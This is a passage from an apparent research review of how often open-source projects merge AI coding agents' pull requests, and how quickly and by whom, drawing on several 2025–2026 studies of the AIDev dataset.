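| Li and colleagues | 500+ stars | February to June | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 52.5% | 61.6% |
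| Nakashima and colleagues | 100+ stars | February to August | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 59.0% | 71.3% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Python, 100+ stars | February to November | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | not available | 75.8% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 10+ stars | February to April | "Generated with Claude Code" | about 78% | 83.8% |

The 59.0% figure is based on Ehsani and colleagues' counts for the same data. The 78% figure is an estimate that includes the 54 open pull requests and assumes the 176 unmatched ones had the same merge rate as the rest.

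Differences in the denominator are the easiest to remove. Counting only closed pull requests narrows the range of merge rates from 31 percentage points to 22, because the lowest rate rises to 61.6%.

Repository popularity probably explains some of the remaining difference, since merge rates rise as the star threshold falls, but the evidence is weak. The 61.6% rate is based on only 86 decided pull requests, so its difference from the 71.3% rate could be chance, as could the difference between 71.3% and 75.8%. Only the 83.8% rate clearly differs from the August figure.

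The study with the highest rate covers the earliest months, so improvements in the agent can't explain the high figure. Claude Code was then still a research preview; Popescu and colleagues date its general release to May 2025. People who try a preview of a command-line tool may be unusually experienced, or unusually willing to work on making its output acceptable, and this could have raised the rate.

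The two search texts, "Generated with Claude Code" and "Co-Authored-By: Claude", may also find pull requests made in different ways. Claude Code adds the first to descriptions it writes itself. The second is mainly a commit signature and probably appears in some descriptions because somebody copied in a commit message. Popescu and colleagues included pull requests with either text, and the published rates don't show whether those with one are merged more often than those with the other.

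Merge rates may also depend on the author's standing in the repository. Everyone in the matched sample had opened other pull requests in the same repository, and many could presumably merge their own work. The pull requests they wrote without Claude Code had a merge rate of 91.0%, or 87.0% in the same months, compared with 82.7% for human-written pull requests in the 500-star repositories. This gap of four to eight points combines the effects of the authors and the repositories, and the data can't separate them.

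These factors overlap too much to divide the 31 points exactly among them. The 84% figure is more relevant for an established contributor working in a familiar project. For popular repositories in general, the 2025 data suggest that projects merged about 60% to 75% of the Claude Code pull requests they decided on.

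## How the kind of change, its size and its test results affect merging

An agent that people mostly use to correct documentation could have a higher merge rate than one they mostly use to fix bugs, even if both write equally good code. People gave the five agents different work in 2025. Bug fixes made up 40% of Copilot's pull requests in AIDev's popular repositories but 20% of Codex's. The agents' merge rates may differ because of their tasks, or because some agents submit larger changes or fail more automated checks.

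### Merge rates by task

AIDev gives each pull request in these repositories one task label, such as feature, fix or documentation. The language model GPT-4.1 mini assigned the labels, which are only approximate. For example, Haque, Ingale and Csallner found in *An Empirical Study of Tests in Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) that between 67% and 94% of the pull requests labelled "test" add or modify a test file, depending on the agent.

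Ehsani and colleagues used the labels to calculate merge rates for each type of task across all 33,596 pull requests. Documentation had the highest rate, at 84%, and performance improvements had the lowest, at 55%. The third column below gives the combined rate for all five agents where they report it, and otherwise a rate calculated from their figures for each agent. The last column gives an estimate of each task's merge rate if each agent's share of that task's pull requests matched its share of the whole dataset.

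| Task | Pull requests | Merge rate over all | Same mix of agents for every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 3,887 | 84% | 83% |
| CI (setup of automated checks) | 411 | 79% | 79% |
| Tests | 2,356 | 79% | 71% |
| Build configuration | 627 | 74% | 76% |
| Features | 14,450 | 71% | 69% |
| Refactoring | 2,288 | 70% | 71% |
| Chores (routine maintenance) | 896 | 69% | 74% |
| Fixes | 8,106 | 64% | 69% |
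| Performance | 340 | 55% | 56% |

Fixes and features show no difference in the last column. Fixes have a lower merge rate in the third column because Copilot and Devin, which have low merge rates for most kinds of work, opened 40% of the fixes and only 25% of the features. Codex opened 86% of the tests, which raises their combined merge rate to 79%. Projects merged only about 45% of the tests from the other four agents.

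Features, fixes, refactoring and tests make up 81% of the pull requests, and their merge rates are within two percentage points of each other when the mix of agents is held constant. Documentation has a clearly higher merge rate and performance work a clearly lower one, but performance work is only 1% of the total. An individual agent's merge rate can still vary by task. For example, projects merged 54% of Devin's features and 43% of its fixes, but they merged Cursor's fixes at a higher rate than its features.

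Mazloomzadeh and colleagues grouped 9,428 agent pull requests in Python projects by subject instead of using AIDev's labels. They had a language model summarize each one, sorted the summaries automatically into 24 topics, and found that 87 of a sample of 100 were in the right topic. Changes to dependencies, build systems and static files such as images had merge rates above 80% in most of the periods they studied. The rates for LLM integration, model evaluation and JSON templates were lower or varied widely, and fell to about 60% or less in at least one period.

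They suggest that the second group needs more knowledge of how the rest of the system behaves. That's plausible, but the topic rates don't account for differences between agents or repositories, so a topic can also have a high rate because a few lenient projects produced most of its pull requests.

### Comparing agents on the same task

A stratified comparison groups pull requests by task and compares the agents only within each task. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* with 7,156 closed pull requests from AIDev. They included only projects with permissive licences, and only pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on.

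Merge rates in this smaller set ranged from 84.0% for chores to 55.4% for performance, with documentation at 82.1% and features at 66.1%. Pinna and colleagues point out that agents may do better on documentation because it is more clearly structured, or that projects may review it less strictly.

For each task, they then tested whether the difference between each pair of agents was larger than chance would usually produce. They had enough pull requests for 64 comparisons. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about three of the 64 would look significant even if the agents didn't differ, so they used a stricter threshold of 0.05/64, or about 0.0008.

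Six comparisons passed, five for fixes and one for features. Devin had the lower acceptance rate in four of the six. Projects merged 83.0% of Codex's fixes and 80.4% of Cursor's, but 45.6% of Devin's.

Pinna and colleagues conclude that no agent is best at every task. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rate for documentation (92.3%) and features (72.6%), and Cursor had the highest for tests (77.8%). However, Claude Code's documentation rate is based on only about 13 pull requests, and none of its leads passed the stricter threshold. The results are consistent with Codex being as good as any other agent at every task.

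Pinna and colleagues call task type a dominant factor in whether pull requests are merged. For fixes, though, acceptance rates differ by 37 percentage points between agents, which is more than the spread between tasks. The paper's statistical tests also treat pull requests from the same repository as independent, which the researchers acknowledge could make differences look more significant than they are.

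### Codex and Copilot with the same tasks

Among the agents in AIDev's popular repositories, Codex has the highest overall merge rate (82.6%) and Copilot the lowest (43.0%). One way to test whether their tasks explain the gap is to calculate what Copilot's overall rate would be if it had received Codex's mix of tasks but kept its own merge rate for each type of task. The rates and counts in this table come from Ehsani and colleagues.

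| Task | Codex's pull requests | Codex's merge rate | Copilot's merge rate | Merges at Copilot's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 10,019 | 81% | 38% | 3,807 |
| Fixes | 4,338 | 82% | 42% | 1,822 |
| Documentation | 2,570 | 92% | 61% | 1,568 |
| Tests | 2,029 | 84% | 37% | 751 |
| Refactoring | 1,413 | 80% | 48% | 678 |
| Chores | 425 | 84% | 44% | 187 |
| Build configuration | 392 | 87% | 50% | 196 |
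| CI | 264 | 86% | 63% | 166 |
| Performance | 207 | 68% | 27% | 56 |
| Style | 130 | 85% | 40% | 52 |
| Reverts | 5 | 80% | 80% | 4 |
| Total | 21,792 | | | 9,287 |

If Copilot had Codex's mix of tasks, its merge rate would be 42.6% (9,287 of 21,792), slightly below its actual rate. Likewise, Codex would keep a rate of 82.6% with Copilot's tasks. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) gives matching counts and rates for both agents, so a misread figure is unlikely to explain these results.

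The mix of tasks explains almost none of the 40-point gap in merge rates between Codex and Copilot. Copilot had many more fixes and fewer features than Codex, but its merge rates for fixes and features differ by only four points, so a different balance of the two would barely change its overall rate. Copilot's merge rate is also far below Codex's for every task except reverts, of which each agent had five.

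The labels are so broad that Copilot's tasks may still have been harder. A fix can be a corrected typo or a repair to code that fails once in a thousand runs. Codex's pull requests were somewhat smaller than Copilot's, which could mean people gave Codex narrower tasks under the same labels.

Better presentation doesn't seem to be the explanation either. Rahman and colleagues used an automatic classifier to identify commit messages that explained both what had changed and why. Averaged across tasks, 32% of Codex's messages met this standard, the lowest share of the five agents. The figure was 41% for Copilot and 68% for Claude Code.

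The repositories are a more likely explanation. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one project, `mochilang/mochi`, received 8,913 of the 33,596 pull requests. Codex almost certainly opened most of these, since no other agent opened that many in the entire dataset. If Codex opened all of them, they make up 41% of its total, and one project's habits strongly affect its acceptance rate for every task. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' model for Python projects, which adjusts for the repository, also reduces the gap between Codex and Copilot from 21 points to 14.

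The gap between Codex and Copilot is smaller still among pull requests that somebody discussed. In Pinna and colleagues' set, 77.9% of Codex's closed pull requests were merged, against 68.0% of Copilot's. That is a difference of ten points, compared with 31 among all closed pull requests. Their filter removed about nine in ten of Codex's pull requests but fewer than half of Copilot's closed ones. It probably excluded many abandoned Copilot drafts, as well as Codex changes merged without comment by the people who ran the agent.

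However, the filter isn't equally strict for the two agents. Copilot opens pull requests under its own account, so a comment from its operator counts as coming from somebody else. A Codex operator is usually also the pull request's creator, so their comments usually don't count as somebody else's.

In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the submitter's characteristics had the strongest relation to merging, for both agent and human pull requests. They fitted statistical models to 40,214 pull requests from AIDev, using 64 features of each.

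### The size of the change

Unmerged agent pull requests tend to be larger than merged ones. Ehsani and colleagues measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which compares every merged pull request with every unmerged one:

Cliff's delta = share of pairs in which the merged one is larger − share in which the unmerged one is larger

Cliff's delta is 0 if neither group tends to be larger, and −1 if every unmerged pull request is larger than every merged one. It was −0.17 for the number of lines changed and −0.10 for the number of files. Leaving ties aside, a delta of −0.17 means that when a merged and an unmerged pull request are compared, the unmerged one is larger in 58.5% of pairs. This tendency is weak, and many large pull requests are merged. The unmerged group includes 2,312 pull requests that were still open.

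Ehsani and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how the odds of a merge change with several characteristics at once. Leaving out two small terms for review activity, it is:

log-odds of a merge = baseline − 0.0000028 × lines − 0.0011 × files − 0.1579 × failed checks

They mistakenly interpret the first coefficient as a fall of about 1% in the odds for each line changed. Adding 1,000 lines lowers the log-odds by 0.0028, which multiplies the odds by e^−0.0028, or 0.9972, a fall of about 0.28%. It would take roughly 3,600 lines to lower the odds by 1%. If each line lowered the odds by 1%, a change of 1,000 lines would have almost no chance of being merged.

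Even the corrected figure probably understates the relation between size and merging. The model assumes that 1,000 extra lines have the same effect on a change of ten lines as on one of 100,000. A few enormous pull requests, such as ones that add generated files, can therefore make the estimated effect of an ordinary line very small. Cliff's delta doesn't have this problem because it depends only on which pull request is larger, not on how much larger it is. A model that estimated the effect of each tenfold increase in size would be more informative.

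Agents with low merge rates might also write larger changes. Larger changes would then be merged less often overall, even if size didn't matter for any one agent. Ehsani and colleagues combined all five agents and didn't include the agent as a variable in their regression, so their figures can't rule this out.

### Failed checks

Failed automated checks are more strongly related to merging than size is. Cliff's delta for the number of failed checks is −0.24. In the regression, each additional failure multiplies the odds of a merge by 0.85. For a pull request with a 71.5% chance of being merged, one additional failure would lower the chance to about 68%, and a total of four additional failures would lower it to about 57%.

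These figures probably don't measure how much maintainers mind failed tests. Ehsani and colleagues counted failures on the last commit of each pull request, so failures fixed before merging don't count, while those in abandoned pull requests do. Failures lead to some closures, but in other cases they remain because the operator had already lost interest.

The number of failed checks also depends on the project. One fault can cause a dozen failed checks if a project runs its tests on a dozen versions of Python, but only one in a project with a simpler setup. If a project requires certain checks to pass, failing one of them blocks the merge whatever the maintainer thinks of the code.

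### Pull requests that include tests

Projects often ask contributors to add tests, so including them might help an agent's pull request get merged. Haque and colleagues compared closed agent pull requests that add or modify at least one test file with those that don't.

| Agent | Median lines changed, without tests | Median lines changed, with tests | Merge rate, without tests | Merge rate, with tests |
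|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 39 | 133 | 86.2% | 85.2% |
| Cursor | 139 | 852 | 75.6% | 71.6% |
| Claude Code | 183 | 1,736 | 70.6% | 72.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | 49 | 323 | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| Devin | 78 | 335 | 60.6% | 44.1% |

Pull requests with tests are three to nine times as large as those without, depending on the agent, but for four of the five agents the merge rates of the two groups are within four points of each other. Tests may make reviewers more willing to accept a large change, or size may have little effect when the extra lines are easy to read, as test code often is. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that the number of lines alone is a poor guide to whether an agent's change will be merged.

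Devin is the exception, with a merge rate 16.5 points lower for pull requests with tests than for those without. This may be partly because Devin closes inactive pull requests. Among its pull requests linked to an issue, only 26.4% of those with tests were merged, and half of them took eight days or more to close. A pull request that waits a week for a reviewer can reach Devin's inactivity limit, and large changes are more likely to wait.

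### Security changes

Siddiq and colleagues searched AIDev for security-related words, read the 2,598 matches, and confirmed 1,293 pull requests whose main purpose was security. Of the 1,130 that were closed, 61.5% were merged, compared with 77.3% of other agent pull requests. They also confirmed 634 human-written security pull requests in the same repositories. The gap there was much smaller, with 79.2% merged compared with 83.5% of other human-written pull requests. They take this to mean that reviewers are especially careful with agents' security changes.

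Most of the agents' 16-point gap comes from which agents did the security work. The published merge rates imply that Copilot and Devin opened 64% of the closed security pull requests, but 27% of all closed ones. If each agent's security changes had been merged as often as its other changes, the combined rate would have been about 65%, so the mix of agents accounts for roughly 12 of the 16 points. The remaining gap of just under four points is about the same as for humans, so there's little evidence that reviewers were harder on agents because the change concerned security.

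Projects merged security changes from Codex and Cursor slightly more often than those agents' other work. For Claude Code, the merge rate was 15 percentage points lower for security changes than for other work, but this figure is based on only 58 closed security pull requests.

Siddiq and colleagues instead attribute most of the gap to size, which they measure by the number of words in the description. Among changes with descriptions of up to 69 words, security changes were merged slightly more often than others. Among those with longer descriptions, 53.4% of security changes and 60.2% of others were merged.

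But description length also differs by agent. The median description of a security change was 42 words for Codex and 336 for Copilot. A comparison among pull requests with short descriptions is therefore probably mostly between Codex's security work and its other work, and the result may reflect the agent as much as the size of the change.

### Difficult tasks and large changes

None of these studies shows that making a given change smaller would get it merged. Difficult tasks tend to need more code and break more tests, and agents are also more likely to get them wrong, so large changes would be merged less often even if no maintainer cared about size. Splitting a flawed 2,000-line change into ten pull requests would not fix its flaws.

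Size can also matter in itself. A maintainer in Ehsani and colleagues' data complained that a pull request was too much to review and asked for smaller ones. It's hard to tell from the merge records how often this happens. A better test would randomly decide, for tasks of similar difficulty, whether the agent submits the work as one pull request or several.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a similar concern, that merge outcomes don't reliably reflect an agent's ability unless one also looks at what happened during review.

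Visible features of a pull request are also weak predictors of whether it will be merged. Siddiq and colleagues trained two models to predict which security pull requests would be rejected, using the lengths of the title and description, the type of security change, the agent and a few similar features. On 339 pull requests not used in training, the models were right 58% and 61% of the time. Guessing that every pull request would be merged would have been right 62% of the time, although the researchers had tuned the models to catch rejections, which can reduce overall accuracy. Their most accurate model, which used the full text of the title and description, was right 71% of the time.

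## How fast agent pull requests are decided, and by whom

In 2025, people merged many agent pull requests within minutes, and the person merging was often the operator who had requested the work. A merge by the operator is weaker evidence of quality than one by a maintainer who had no part in the work. Decision times are fairly easy to measure, but it is harder to establish who checked the code because GitHub doesn't record who read a change, only who commented on, approved or merged it.

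### From opening to merge or closure

In their June 2025 sample of repositories with at least 500 stars, Li and colleagues measured how long each pull request took to be merged or closed after it was opened. The table gives the median in hours for each outcome.

| Author | Median hours to merge | Median hours to closure without a merge | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.9 | 27.6 | 7.1% |
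| OpenAI Codex | 0.3 | 2.4 | 13.4% |
| Devin | 2.2 | 93.9 | 2.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 17.2 | 4.6 | 29.7% |
| Cursor | 2.4 | 1.1 | 27.1% |
| Claude Code | 6.9 | 1.8 | 14.8% |

Half of Codex's merged pull requests were merged within 0.3 hours (18 minutes), compared with almost four hours for human pull requests. Copilot's pull requests took the longest to merge, but projects that rejected them usually did so within a few hours. Devin's unmerged pull requests stayed open for a median of almost four days.

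Merge times for Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from human ones. Devin's times did, but the effect was negligible by Cliff's delta, the pairwise measure that Ehsani and colleagues used for the size of changes. A delta is negligible by the usual convention if it is below 0.147, so an unmerged Devin pull request took longer than an unmerged human one in at most about 57% of pairs, even though Devin's median is more than three times as long. The largest effect in the table, the speed of Codex's merges, is medium.

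Li and colleagues suggest that reviewers can decide quickly on Codex's pull requests because these are often either clearly correct or clearly flawed, and that reviewers have more trouble validating Copilot's. They also warn that the quick decisions may reflect superficial review. But decision times could differ this much even if the code were equally good, because the agents open pull requests at different stages of the work and different people decide on them.

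### The agent's working time

Copilot opens its pull request before it writes any code, so its time to decision includes the time the agent spends working. The median working session took 12.8 minutes, about 1% of the median time to a merge, which was 17.2 hours. Three quarters of sessions took less than 18.5 minutes, and about one in twenty took more than an hour. Nearly all of the 17.2 hours therefore comes after the agent's first session, while the pull request waits for someone to approve the automated checks, read the code, or request revisions, which take another session.

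Codex does its work before opening the pull request, so none of that time counts towards the 18 minutes. A human contributor may also have spent days on a change before opening a pull request. The medians therefore can't show which agent went from task to merged change fastest.

Li and colleagues compared Copilot's working time with figures from Apache projects, where over half of the minor issues took people more than half a day to resolve and over half of the major ones took more than five days. The comparison favours Copilot because the time to resolve an issue includes waiting for somebody to take it up and for a review, while Copilot's 12.8 minutes includes neither.

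Time to decision measures how long a pull request stays open, which can differ greatly from how long someone spends reading it. If a maintainer first looks at Copilot's pull request the morning after it was opened and merges it two minutes later, the recorded time includes the overnight wait. Review done before a pull request is opened isn't counted, so an hour that an operator spends studying a Codex change beforehand doesn't appear in the data.

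### Pull requests that nobody has decided yet

The medians also leave out pull requests that were still open when the data were collected. If some of these are merged later, they will be slow merges, so the current medians are too short. The problem is worst for agents with many open pull requests, such as Copilot and Cursor.

Leaving out open pull requests can make the median decision time look far too short. Suppose researchers collect ten pull requests. Projects decided four of them after one hour and a fifth after 72 hours. Another four are still open after 24 hours, and the last is still open after 100 hours. The median for the five decided pull requests is one hour, but six of the ten have waited at least 24 hours.

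Survival analysis avoids this by using the open pull requests for as long as researchers could observe them. Medical researchers developed it for studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. The standard estimate, the Kaplan–Meier curve, multiplies together one factor for each time at which a decision came:

share undecided after time t = product, over all decision times up to t, of (1 − decisions at that time ÷ pull requests still under observation just before it)

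In the example, the first factor is 1 − 4/10, which leaves 60% undecided after one hour. The four newer pull requests drop out at 24 hours because their later outcomes are unknown. Two are still under observation at 72 hours, when a project decides one of them. The second factor is therefore 1 − 1/2, which reduces the undecided share to 30%. This is the first time the share falls below half, so the estimated median time to decision is 72 hours instead of one hour.

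This estimate depends on just two pull requests, and it assumes that the open ones will be decided as fast as others of the same age, which isn't true of abandoned drafts. But it at least accounts for the half of the pull requests that were still open.

Merges and closures need to be analyzed separately, because a pull request closed unmerged is normally no longer a candidate for merging. A simple approach is to calculate the share of all opened pull requests merged by a given time. The medians in the table give this share at one time for each agent, since half of the merges came within the median time. Projects had merged about 33% of all Codex pull requests after 18 minutes and 38% of all human ones after 3.9 hours, but only 19% of Copilot's after 17.2 hours. Copilot's merges were thus slow even when its open pull requests are counted.

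The 4.6-hour median for Copilot's unmerged closures doesn't show how long a failed Copilot pull request normally stays open, because it covers only those that had already been closed. Projects had closed 32% of Copilot's pull requests unmerged, and another 30% were still open. If projects eventually closed all of the open ones unmerged too, the median would move close to the slowest of the current closures.

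### How widely the times vary

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on decision times for agent pull requests meant to fix performance problems, such as slow code or heavy memory use. It covers 1,262 of these pull requests from the five agents and Google's Jules, in repositories with more than 100 stars, with data up to October 2025. Of these, 1,105 had been decided, and 57% of the decided ones were merged.

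The median time to a decision was 1.2 hours for merged pull requests and 24.3 hours for those closed without merging. The middle half of the merges took between 6 minutes and 16 hours, and the middle half of the closures took between 1.6 hours and about a week. Decisions came within an hour for 49% of merges and 22% of closures, and took more than a week for 6% of merges and 26% of closures.

Some of the slow closures don't reflect a human decision. Devin closed 37 of its own pull requests with a standard message about inactivity, a median of 209.8 hours after opening them. One changed how Cal.com, a scheduling application, loads its availability page. No human commented on it, and it closed one second after Devin posted the message. The time to decision in such cases depends on Devin's seven-day inactivity rule.

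The seven-day rule explains only part of Devin's slow closures in the June sample. It cannot have closed any pull request before 168 hours, and more than half of Devin's closures came earlier than that. The median was still 93.9 hours, so people must also have been fairly slow to close them.

### Merge times with the same author and project

Watanabe and colleagues compared Claude Code pull requests with human ones by the same authors in the same repositories and found almost no difference in time to merge. The median was 1.23 hours for Claude Code, about 11 minutes longer than the 1.04 hours for the human pull requests.

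Watanabe and colleagues compared merge speeds with a log-rank test, a method from survival analysis. Each time a pull request is merged, the test compares the number of merges in each group with the number expected if both groups were merged at the same pace. They found no significant difference, which doesn't prove that the speeds were equal. They had also excluded the 54 open Claude Code pull requests, so they didn't use the method's main advantage, which is that it can include pull requests that are still open.

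Even so, their result suggests that much of the variation between agents comes from the people and projects involved. The same developers waited about an hour for a merge whether or not they used Claude Code. In the more popular repositories that Li and colleagues studied, the median waits were several times longer for both groups. Many of the developers in the matched comparison could probably merge their own pull requests without waiting for anyone else.

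### Who leaves a review

In the June sample, 58.2% of agent pull requests and 75.3% of human ones had no recorded review. People alone reviewed 21.8% of the agent pull requests and 14.7% of the human ones. Bots, either alone or alongside a person, reviewed the remaining 20.1% of agent pull requests and 10.0% of human ones.

Agents' work thus received more recorded reviews than human work despite the 18-minute merges, but the figures differ a lot between agents. Humans were the only reviewers of about a third of Devin's and Cursor's pull requests and a quarter of Claude Code's. For Codex, reviews by bots alone were about as common as reviews by people alone. Copilot stands out, with both a person and a bot reviewing 37.4% of its pull requests.

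Copilot requests a review from its operator when it finishes, which could partly explain why a higher share of its pull requests are reviewed. The data don't distinguish these reviews from those by independent maintainers, so the higher share doesn't necessarily mean that more people looked at the code.

### Operators who merge their own agents' work

The account that merged a pull request is a better indication of who made the decision than its reviews are. Qi and colleagues identified the merging accounts for the performance fixes. With Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, the operator's account usually opens the pull request, so a self-merge can be identified by checking whether the same account merged it.

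| Agent | Merged performance fixes | Merged by the operator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 296 | 81% |
| Cursor | 37 | 95% |
| Claude Code | 37 | 84% |

These percentages amount to 306 self-merges, about five in six of the three agents' merges. The figures for Cursor and Claude Code are based on only 37 merges each, so the difference between them isn't meaningful.

Operators completed 209 of the 306 self-merges within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no text from a human. The published totals imply that only about 30% of the other merges came within an hour. About two thirds of all merges completed within an hour were operators accepting their own agents' work.

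One quick merge failed to fix the problem it was meant to solve. The owner of the audio player `wavesurfer.js` opened a Codex pull request to store a spectrogram's data so that zooming would not require recalculating it. The owner merged the 19-line change four minutes later, without a comment. The code checks a stored value that it never sets, so the player still recalculates the data every time it draws decoded audio.

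For Copilot, Devin and Jules, someone other than the listed author made every merge for which Qi and colleagues could identify the merger. But the listed author is a bot, and the person who merges its work may be the one who requested it, so these merges don't show that someone independent made the decision. In one Devin pull request that they use as an example, a maintainer suggested a stricter limit for a new speed test three minutes after opening, a second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it after 1.1 hours. The merging account appears to belong to the person named in the description as having asked Devin for the work. The second maintainer's approval was independent, but the merge alone would not show that it happened.

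The evidence is mixed for Qi and colleagues' claim that the ranking of agents by merge rate largely follows this difference in accounts. Codex and Claude Code, which work through their operators' accounts, both had 73% of their decided performance fixes merged, compared with 50% for Copilot and 30% for Devin. But Cursor also works through operators' accounts and had only 42% merged, while Jules has a bot account and had 73% merged, though from just 15 fixes. Permission to merge makes acceptance easier, but operators also closed many of their own agents' pull requests.

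The relation is clearer when the pull requests are grouped by how the account that opened them is connected to the project. Projects merged 77% of the fixes opened by a repository's owner, 51% of those from previous contributors, and 3 of 48 from accounts with no recorded connection. Bot accounts complicate this comparison too, because GitHub lists a bot as unconnected until the repository has merged something from it.

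### Self-merging among frequent Claude Code users

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) found an even higher rate of self-merging. It used a sample of 2,019 pull requests for a natural experiment on whether a better model raises the merge rate. Authors merged 95% of these pull requests themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The 95% is probably a share of merged pull requests only, because Hua reports the separate rates for authors inside the project (97%) and outside it (94%) as shares of merges.

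Nearly all of the outside authors whose work was merged had merged it themselves, which requires write access, although GitHub's public records did not list them as owners, members or collaborators of the repositories. Hua deliberately included 1,019 pull requests from outside authors, about half of the sample. Before the experiment, outside authors had opened only about a fifth of these developers' pull requests, so including more of them should have made self-merges less common.

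Hua attributes this to the public records, which leave out private memberships and collaborator permissions. Someone who appears to be an outsider can be an employee of the company that owns the repository. Hua had expected outside authors' pull requests to show how other people judged the agent's work, but found they could not be used for this. Other studies that use GitHub's label to separate insiders from outsiders may have the same problem.

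The sample also comes from an unusual group of 194 developers, who averaged about ten pull requests each and had all tried a new Claude model within three days of its release. Before that, the median developer in the larger group Hua sampled from had opened 34 pull requests in about two weeks, two thirds of the pull requests were in the author's own repositories, and 74% were merged within an hour. The high rate of self-merging is therefore unsurprising, and it can't be applied to popular projects in general.

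Hua also cannot tell whether a person or a script made a given merge. A developer can write a script that merges a pull request once its automated checks pass, and the merge appears under the developer's account. "Merged by the author" therefore means only that the author's account accepted the change, and the author may not have read it.

### The fall in merges without review

Projects seem to have become less willing to merge agents' work without review since mid-2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* analyzes 2,860 repositories up to February 2026. When agents first began to spread, more than 50% of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human pull requests. The share of repositories that merged all their agent pull requests without review also fell, from 34% in May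 2025 to 13%.

This figure and Hua's finding that 90% had no approval from another account measure different things, though they seem at first to conflict, especially as Hua's pull requests date from May to July 2026. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* counts a pull request as reviewed even if the only human in its discussion is the author. If a developer comments on a Claude Code pull request and then merges it personally, that paper counts it as reviewed, while Hua's study counts it as self-merged without another person's approval.

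The table sets these figures beside the others. The percentages for "nobody except the author" are the sum of two published groups.

| Source | What the percentage covers | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, to June 2025 | All pull requests with no formal review by a person or bot | 58.2% | 75.3% |
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, mid-2025 | Merged, no human review | over 50% | about 14% |
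| Same, February 2026 | Merged, no human review | about 12% | about 14% |
| Same, average of the projects' rates | Merged, no human review | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Same, average of the projects' rates | Merged, nobody except the author took part | 74.6% | 52.0% |
| Hua, May to July 2026 | No approval from another account | 90% | not available |

Much of the conflict disappears in the fifth row, where an average of about three quarters of each project's agent pull requests had no visible human involvement beyond the author's. This is closer to Hua's 90% than to the 12% in the third row.

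The choice of repositories probably explains much of the remaining difference. The 2,860 repositories all had at least ten stars, and at least one pull request from an agent and one from a human between May and November 2025. These conditions exclude many personal projects that have nobody else to review pull requests. Hua set no such conditions, and most of those developers' work was in their own repositories.

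The two rates are also calculated differently. The 12% is a pooled rate, so busy projects dominate it, while the 34.5% is an average of the projects' rates over the whole period, including the early months with little review. The median project's rate of merging without review was close to zero in every month, for both agent and human pull requests. So in mid-2025 the typical project already reviewed nearly all the agent pull requests it merged, at least by this broad definition of review, while a minority merged large numbers unreviewed.

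Changes in projects' habits may explain only part of the fall from over 50% to 12%. Codex opened most of the visible agent pull requests in mid-2025, and other agents became more common later. If Codex's operators reviewed less on GitHub because they had already read the code, a smaller share for Codex would lower the overall rate even if nobody became more careful. Among projects that merged anything unreviewed, the rate of unreviewed merges was 69% for agents' test changes, 41% for their refactoring and 25% for their bug fixes, so a shift from tests to other work would also lower the overall rate.

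Merge times lengthened over the same period, which is consistent with more review. The median for agent pull requests rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026, and the median for human ones rose from about five hours to eight. Leaving out pull requests that were still open can't explain the increase, because it would make the most recent months look faster. But human pull requests also slowed, which suggests that something besides caution about agents, such as a heavier workload, contributed.

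Individual reviewers may have gone in the opposite direction. The researchers note that Yu and colleagues found reviewers approving more and commenting less as they gained experience with agents. Both trends can occur together if more projects require human review of agents' work while reviewers grow more trusting.

### Whether the operator counts as a reviewer

In the average project, 40.1% of merged agent pull requests have only their author in the discussion, compared with 21.5% of merged human ones. Which agent pull requests fall in this group depends on whether the agent or its operator is considered the author.

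The share of agent pull requests reviewed by someone other than the author depends on whether the agent or its operator counts as the author. If the agent is the author, reviews by the operator count, and the share is 65.5%, compared with 48.0% for human pull requests. If the agent is only a tool and the operator is the author, the share falls to 25.4%. The published data support either calculation.

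Review by someone other than the agent's operator seems closer to what projects want. An operator can catch the agent's mistakes but will probably miss a misunderstanding in their own request. Review by someone else also spreads knowledge of the code within the project. But if the concern is whether agents' mistakes reach a project unseen, an operator who reads every line is much better than no reviewer.

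### Pull requests that only bots reviewed

Some pull requests get comments only from review bots, which are programs that examine a proposed change and post their findings. Many of these bots now use language models, and they often come from the same company as the agent. Li and colleagues found that Copilot's own review bot supplied 91.0% of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. They warn that a reviewer from the same provider as the agent may miss the same kinds of errors.

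In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) compared the outcomes of agent pull requests in AIDev by who had commented on the code. They used 2,456 pull requests that had review comments but no formal verdict. They excluded those with a verdict because no pull request in their data with only bot reviewers had one. The last column here is calculated from their counts.

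| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed unmerged | Still open | Merge rate over all | Merge rate over closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots only | 281 | 127 | 98 | 56 | 45.2% | 56.4% |
| More bots than people | 117 | 74 | 17 | 26 | 63.2% | 81.3% |
| Equal numbers | 604 | 369 | 128 | 107 | 61.1% | 74.2% |
| More people than bots | 278 | 189 | 41 | 48 | 68.0% | 82.2% |
| People only | 1,176 | 804 | 254 | 118 | 68.4% | 76.0% |

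Projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests with comments only from bots and 68.4% of those with comments only from people. The association is statistically significant and remains when open pull requests are excluded, although the gap narrows from 23 percentage points to 20. But more human involvement doesn't consistently go with a higher merge rate. Among closed pull requests, two of the three groups with comments from both bots and people had higher merge rates than the people-only group.

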